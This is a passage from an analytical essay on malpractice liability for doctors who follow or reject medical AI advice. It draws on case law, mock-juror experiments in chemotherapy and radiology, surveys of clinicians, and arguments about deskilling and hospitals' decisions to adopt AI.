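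Berz argues that average accuracy cannot create a duty to follow AI. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in the case, who may be unusually good. It may also do well overall but badly for kinds of patients who were rare in its training data. A patient suing a doctor for ignoring the system would have to show that its superiority was decisive for this patient and this doctor, and Berz thinks this will rarely be possible.

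She would recognize a duty only under stricter conditions. The doctor must be using the system lawfully and for a suitable patient, and must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why it made its recommendation. The system must also have been endorsed by an authoritative body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the English health service. Until these conditions hold, the doctor has discretion over whether to follow the advice. Once they hold, a doctor who departs from it must explain why, and unease about the system is not a sufficient explanation.

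Oncology-AI would not clearly qualify. It has regulatory approval and the hospital uses it routinely, but the story includes no endorsement by a body like NICE and no reasons for the recommended dose. On Berz's account, rejecting its advice would therefore not in itself make a doctor negligent. Accepting it could be riskier, because Berz thinks a doctor may have to investigate further when the stakes are grave and a recommendation has no discernible rationale. A fivefold dose of chemotherapy seems to be such a case, yet both American samples rated the doctor who gave it on the AI's advice above 5 out of 7.

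The most debatable part of Berz's proposal is the requirement that the output be understandable. She notes that doctors can rely on a drug without knowing the details of its trials because they know it met clear standards of safety and efficacy. She argues that AI systems do not yet come with comparable assurance. If they did, it would be less obvious why a doctor also needed an explanation of each recommendation. Her best answer is probably that a doctor needs the explanation to notice when a patient is an exception.

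None of this contradicts the experiments, which are about what people think and not what the law should demand, but it does limit what can follow from them. In the United States, jurors who saw AI advice as the new standard, as Stremitzer suggested they might, could apply that view in the cases that reach them, whereas in England that view would first have to become responsible medical opinion.

American scholars also resist treating an AI system's output as the standard of care. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, said in Medical Economics' *Defining AI liability* (2025) that he did not expect patients to argue that "whatever the AI says is the standard of care". The test is still what a reasonable physician would have done. But in another part of *Defining AI liability*, he said that a doctor who uses an AI tool widely accepted in her specialty has "by definition" met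 her duty of care. This seems too strong if it covers every recommendation the tool makes. Oncologists could generally accept a dosing system and still expect a colleague to question a dose that looked dangerous.

Sara Gerke, who co-wrote the 2019 article, has not changed her practical advice. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), she said that for now the safest way to use AI is to confirm a doctor's own judgment. She cited the juror study as a sign that this could change, but did not think the participants' views had yet made it safe to rely on nonstandard advice. The Medical Economics article describes the AI advice in that study as correct, but the advice that doctors accepted was always wrong for the patient, so the participants were more forgiving than the article implies.

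### What courts have decided

Court decisions would be better evidence than surveys or doctrine, but there are few. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The medical cases fell into three groups: faulty software for managing care or resources, software that doctors consulted when making decisions about patients, and software that malfunctioned inside devices. Only the second group resembles the chemotherapy example.

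Mello told Stanford Health Policy, in *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, that the signals specific to AI were "pretty faint", so the best guide was how courts had handled ordinary software. Guha likewise told Kusterbeck (2024), in *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging*, that courts were treating AI like traditional software. Courts could therefore apply rulings about simple programs to AI systems that work very differently.

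The study also points to a protection for doctors that does not depend on jurors' attitudes. A patient who sues a doctor for following an AI system's advice has to show that following it was unreasonable. Mello and Guha write that because these systems perform differently for different groups of patients, it is hard to prove that the doctor should have known the output was unreliable for that particular patient. Uneven performance could also help a doctor who rejected the advice, since she could argue that she had reason to doubt it.

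The best-known medical case is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a heart-screening clinic after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic ran several tests and sent the data to HeartWise, whose software marked each result as normal or abnormal. The report listed his heart ultrasound as normal, and his mother said a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died less than three weeks later of an arrhythmia caused by a congenital heart condition.

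The Alabama Supreme Court revived the negligence claims against the doctors because nobody had properly presented those claims to the lower court before it ruled for the doctors. The court did not decide whether it was reasonable to rely on the report. Mello and Guha write that the case could proceed to trial on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinized the software's result or reached the right conclusion themselves, which makes the decision sound like a ruling on relying on software.

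The court upheld the dismissal of the negligence claims against HeartWise, the developer, but allowed a fraud claim to continue. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* explains that HeartWise's license left the clinic responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, so the company owed no duty of care on those matters. A contract like that leaves the doctors as the main targets of a negligence claim, whatever jurors think of the software.

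The law firm still finds little case law on duty or causation when patients blame AI tools for an injury. In November 2026, more than three years after the *Sampson* ruling, Bettelheim also gave that case as the example of a lawsuit over an algorithm-driven medical decision. In both *Sampson* and *Skounakis*, the patient died after doctors relied on a program's output, and the appeal judges sent the claims against those doctors back to the lower court.

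## Whether liability law slows or speeds the use of medical AI

Price, Gerke and Cohen assumed that doctors respond to the threat of liability. Tobia and colleagues, replying to them in 2021, relied on the same assumption when they concluded that malpractice law is unlikely to undermine the use of AI in precision medicine and "may even encourage" it. But the participants in their study judged a fictional doctor after the fact, and none of them had to decide whether to follow an AI system or buy one.

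The conclusion has since become more cautious. In 2023, Tacconelli wrote only that this kind of law "would not undermine or impede" medical AI. By 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues were saying that liability rules "do not necessarily pose a barrier". They still think doctors have a strong legal incentive to accept standard advice.

Using medical AI involves several decisions, and liability law may affect them differently. A doctor decides whether to follow a particular recommendation and, over time, how much to rely on the system, for instance whether to form her own opinion before looking at its answer. A hospital decides whether to buy the system.

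### Following one recommendation

Stremitzer's advice leaves a doctor free to reject a standard recommendation that she strongly believes is wrong. For liability purposes, how strong that belief has to be depends on how much following the recommendation would shield her, because a large enough shield can outweigh a real difference in harm between following the recommendation and rejecting it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor whose patient is harmed has a 30 percent chance of being found liable if she followed the AI and a 50 percent chance if she rejected its advice. She thinks the AI's treatment has a 10 percent chance of harming this patient and that her own choice has an 8 percent chance. Her overall risk of liability is then:

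Following: 0.10 × 0.30 = 3 percent

Rejecting: 0.08 × 0.50 = 4 percent

Her own choice is better for the patient but legally riskier for her. Rejecting the AI's advice is legally safer for her only if it brings the chance of harm below 6 percent, since 0.06 × 0.50 is also 3 percent. Between 6 and 10 percent, she faces less legal risk if she chooses the more harmful treatment.

More generally, rejecting the AI's advice lowers her legal risk only if it reduces the chance of harm by a larger percentage than following the advice reduces the chance of liability. Here, following the advice reduces the chance of liability from 50 percent to 30, or by 40 percent, so she would need to expect rejecting it to reduce the chance of harm by more than 40 percent. If the liability figures were 50 and 45 percent, a reduction of just over 10 percent would be enough. The experimental ratings are not probabilities,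 so the size of the distortion in practice is unknown.

Stremitzer's point that a doctor can lower her legal risk by rejecting bad advice therefore holds only when rejecting it reduces harm enough. Tacconelli and colleagues state the condition more exactly, writing that a doctor needs "a firm belief that nonstandard care offers a significantly better outcome" to overrule standard advice. They also accept that doctors do not choose treatments by liability alone, and many would surely choose the 8 percent option.

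Doctors have the strongest incentive to follow AI advice when it recommends standard care, which is also when AI adds the least. Most doctors would have given that care anyway, so the law changes nothing for them. It does affect a doctor who has a good reason to depart from standard care, perhaps because she knows something about the patient that is missing from the file. She already took a legal risk by giving nonstandard care, and now she also has to explain why she went against the AI. A system that mostly confirms standard care could therefore make personalized treatment by doctors rarer. The experiments found little or no incentive to accept nonstandard advice, which is where precision medicine is supposed to help.

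Nielsen told Buvat and colleagues that "rubber stamping is a concern" and that doctors need to stay engaged while they remain exposed to liability. The invented example shows how the shield could contribute to rubber stamping. Checking a recommendation carefully takes time, and a doctor who finds only a modest reason to disagree is still legally safest following the recommendation.

In the same interview, Stremitzer suggested that doctors record their disagreements with the AI even when they follow it. Developers could then look for the kinds of cases where doctors and the system regularly differ. This is a good idea for improving the tools, but a doctor might hesitate to write such a note because a patient's lawyer would learn from it that she had doubts and went ahead.

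### Protection for following, or blame for rejecting

Neither chemotherapy experiment included a doctor who had no AI advice for comparison, so neither can show whether doctors should welcome having an AI system at all. Michael Bernstein, the law professor Brian Sheppard and their colleagues made that comparison in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment with more than 1,300 mock jurors, some of whom read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed without any AI involved.

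A second experiment, published in March 2026, used the same case to test whether the radiologist's workflow affects perceived liability. In both versions, the AI system correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist saw no bleeding, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In one version she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other she read it before seeing the result and again afterward.

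| Brain bleed case: the radiologist missed the bleed | Mock jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI (2025) | about 56% |
| AI also missed it (2025) | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its negative results are wrong (2025) | about 33% |
| AI found it (2025) | about 73% |
| AI found it, one reading (2026) | about 75% |
| AI found it, readings before and after the AI result (2026) | about 53% |

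In the 2025 experiment, the share of participants siding with the patient was 23 points higher when the doctor disagreed with a correct AI than when the doctor agreed with a mistaken one. Compared with the no-AI group, agreeing with the AI lowered that share by 6 points, while disagreeing raised it by 17. Even if every participant judged this case, equal groups would have had only about 270 people each. With groups of that size, a 6-point difference could easily be chance, but a 17-point difference almost certainly is not.

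In this case, most of the effect was a rejection penalty, the added blame for going against AI advice compared with using no AI. Bernstein told Brown University that missing something the AI correctly finds could be worse for radiologists than missing it "with no AI in the first place". If chemotherapy cases work the same way, a doctor who follows the AI would be about as exposed to liability as she was before the hospital bought the AI, and "shield" is a misleading name for what Stremitzer and his coauthors found.

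The radiology and chemotherapy cases may not work the same way. An AI system's alarm is evidence that the bleed was visible on the scan, so jurors might reasonably conclude that a careful radiologist would have seen it. A recommended chemotherapy dose is weaker evidence of what the doctor could have noticed. The radiologist also gets no credit for providing standard care, since missing a bleed is not standard care. The chemotherapy case therefore needs its own comparison group without AI.

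Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong can also change the balance. When both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed, telling jurors the system's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong, reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. That is well below the 56 percent for a radiologist without AI, so following the AI protected the radiologist in this version. 2 Minute Medicine reports that telling jurors the error rate for false alarms also helped the radiologist. Bernstein says people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect" until someone corrects them.

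An independent first reading helped about as much. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist read once, compared with 74 of 140 when the radiologist read twice. Penn State describes the first group as almost 50 percent more likely to side with the patient, but these counts make it about 41 percent. The rate for two readings, 53 percent, is close to the 56 percent for no AI in the earlier experiment. This suggests that the first reading removed most of the rejection penalty, although the comparison is rough because the samples were separate.

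The 2026 experiment cannot show why double reading worked. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice, or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it. If only the order matters, a single reading before the AI result might work nearly as well and take less time. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, adds that nobody knows whether double reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

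### Over-reliance and lost skill

A rejection penalty can influence a doctor before anyone sues her. Grayson Baird, a coauthor of both radiology experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have incentives not to disagree with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who doubts an alarm but goes along with it will order more scans and tests, which burden the patient and raise health care costs. The law would then increase AI's influence without necessarily improving care.

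In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued that once machines are demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors and hospitals to use them. A doctor who overrode the machine would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk". Hospitals would need and train fewer specialists in that field, and the remaining doctors would get less practice.

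The loss of skill could eventually damage the AI systems too, because people produce much of the data used to train them. Suppose a system consistently misreads some set of symptoms and doctors always act on its diagnosis. The records will then contain few patients who were diagnosed or treated differently, so a later system will have little data from which to learn the right answer. Froomkin and his coauthors call this a "diagnostic monoculture" and warn that an outside observer might not notice the error either. They would change the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a human doctor, but admit this would be expensive because hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctor.

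They also concede that cheap machines could produce much the same result even without malpractice law. So if doctors did lose these skills, it would be hard to attribute the loss to the law alone, and changing the standard of care would address only part of the cause.

The respectable minority rule, which Price, Gerke and Cohen expect to protect older practice for some time, should slow this change. The rule works well for choices between treatments, but it seems weaker for diagnosis, because no group of competent doctors approves of missing a visible bleed. A radiologist could defend reading scans without AI as an accepted method, but if she dismissed an AI's alarm, she would still have to defend the reading itself. The rule may therefore be most useful to doctors who never use the AI, which would slow adoption instead of preserving independent judgment among those who do.

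If wider use makes following AI advice seem more reasonable, the pressure to follow it could still grow, as Tobia and colleagues predicted. Tobia told Buvat and colleagues that people would "grow increasingly tolerant" of doctors relying on AI advice.

The two American surveys do not show such a trend, and the prediction does not distinguish between using AI and following its advice. Doctors might use AI widely and still overrule it often, and jurors who learned this from expert witnesses could come to see overruling it as normal.

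In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 425 of 524 respondents were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely too much on AI diagnoses without questioning them. This seems to conflict with the experiments, but the same person could want doctors to question AI in general and still blame a doctor who questioned it when it was right.

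### What doctors fear

Any effect of liability law on doctors' behavior depends on what they believe about the law, which may differ from what jurors would decide. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and had access to an AI system for detecting brain bleeds. Twenty-one of them, about a third, felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the system, and one wrote that it "could potentially 'frame' me".

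The fear does not seem to have made them trust the system. Only 2 of the 65 said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, while 33 trusted it when it agreed with them. Only 4 said they looked less carefully at scans the AI had labeled negative. These radiologists mostly treat AI as confirmation of their own judgment, as Price, Gerke and Cohen expected doctors to do, though perhaps for a different reason. Only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

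The survey is limited evidence of how radiologists behave, because they may not notice, or may not admit, that they check negative scans less carefully. It also asked about legal vulnerability only for overriding the AI, not for following it, so the answers cannot show whether radiologists fear one more than the other.

Other doctors report fears of legal trouble both from using AI and from ignoring its advice. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, one said AI would be more welcome if the risk of litigation fell, and another expected to be sued "for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". In the interviews for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 3 of 20 clinicians worried about the legal consequences of not following a recommendation, while 2 thought AI could help them justify their decisions.

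Some of this worry may fade with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes radiologists in the English health service who were at first wary of disagreeing with a chest X-ray system but soon became comfortable overriding it. A review of colonoscopy research, *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, found that the share of respondents concerned about accountability ranged from 12 to 85 percent across four studies. In the study where 85 percent were concerned, 28 percent were familiar with AI. In another study from the same country, 77 percent were familiar with AI and 19 percent were concerned. But a third of the teleradiologists still felt exposed even though they used their system routinely.

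### Buying the system

Tacconelli and colleagues leave the question of whether liability should make a hospital buy AI to future research. Sheppard told Penn State that findings like those from the radiology experiments are "vital" to people making that decision. The 2025 figures allow a rough calculation, though the researchers did not do it themselves.

If the chance of liability equals the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient, which was 56 percent without AI, a hospital where missed brain bleeds would harm 100 patients can expect 56 findings of liability. If the hospital buys an AI system, the worst case is that the AI flagged every bleed its radiologists still miss. The rate is then 73 percent, so 77 harmed patients would produce about 56 findings of liability. Total liability therefore falls even in the worst case if the system prevents more than about 23 of the 100 injuries.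 With two readings, the rate drops to about 53 percent, and liability falls even if the system prevents no injuries.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the system, the time for extra readings and any harm from false alarms. It still supports Price, Gerke and Cohen's general point that AI could raise the chance of liability for each injury and yet be worth adopting because there are fewer injuries.

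A hospital can therefore have reason to like a system that its doctors have reason to dislike. The hospital benefits from the lower total, but an individual radiologist faces the rejection penalty whenever she disagrees with the AI and turns out to be wrong. A hospital rule requiring a first reading without AI would protect her, while a rule that discouraged overriding the system would push her to accept its readings uncritically. Tacconelli and colleagues expect malpractice law to affect doctors largely through such rules, professional guidance and insurers' demands.

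Price, Gerke and Cohen write that malpractice insurance and reimbursement also influence purchases, as does whether using AI becomes part of the standard that hospitals themselves must meet. In the interview with Buvat and colleagues, Nielsen worried that competition could lead hospitals to adopt tools "before they are fully vetted". If it did, a legal push toward faster adoption would be unwelcome.

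Price and Cohen, in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems. They argue that existing tort rules give poor incentives for safe and effective use, partly because the same AI can perform very differently from one place to another. If a developer kept secret the information a hospital needed to adapt and monitor the AI, liability would shift to the developer. A hospital can compare an AI's advice with the outcomes of thousands of patients, which a doctor deciding about one patient cannot do. Hospital liability might also reduce the personal risk a doctor takes when she disagrees with the AI, unless the hospital responded by ordering her to follow it.
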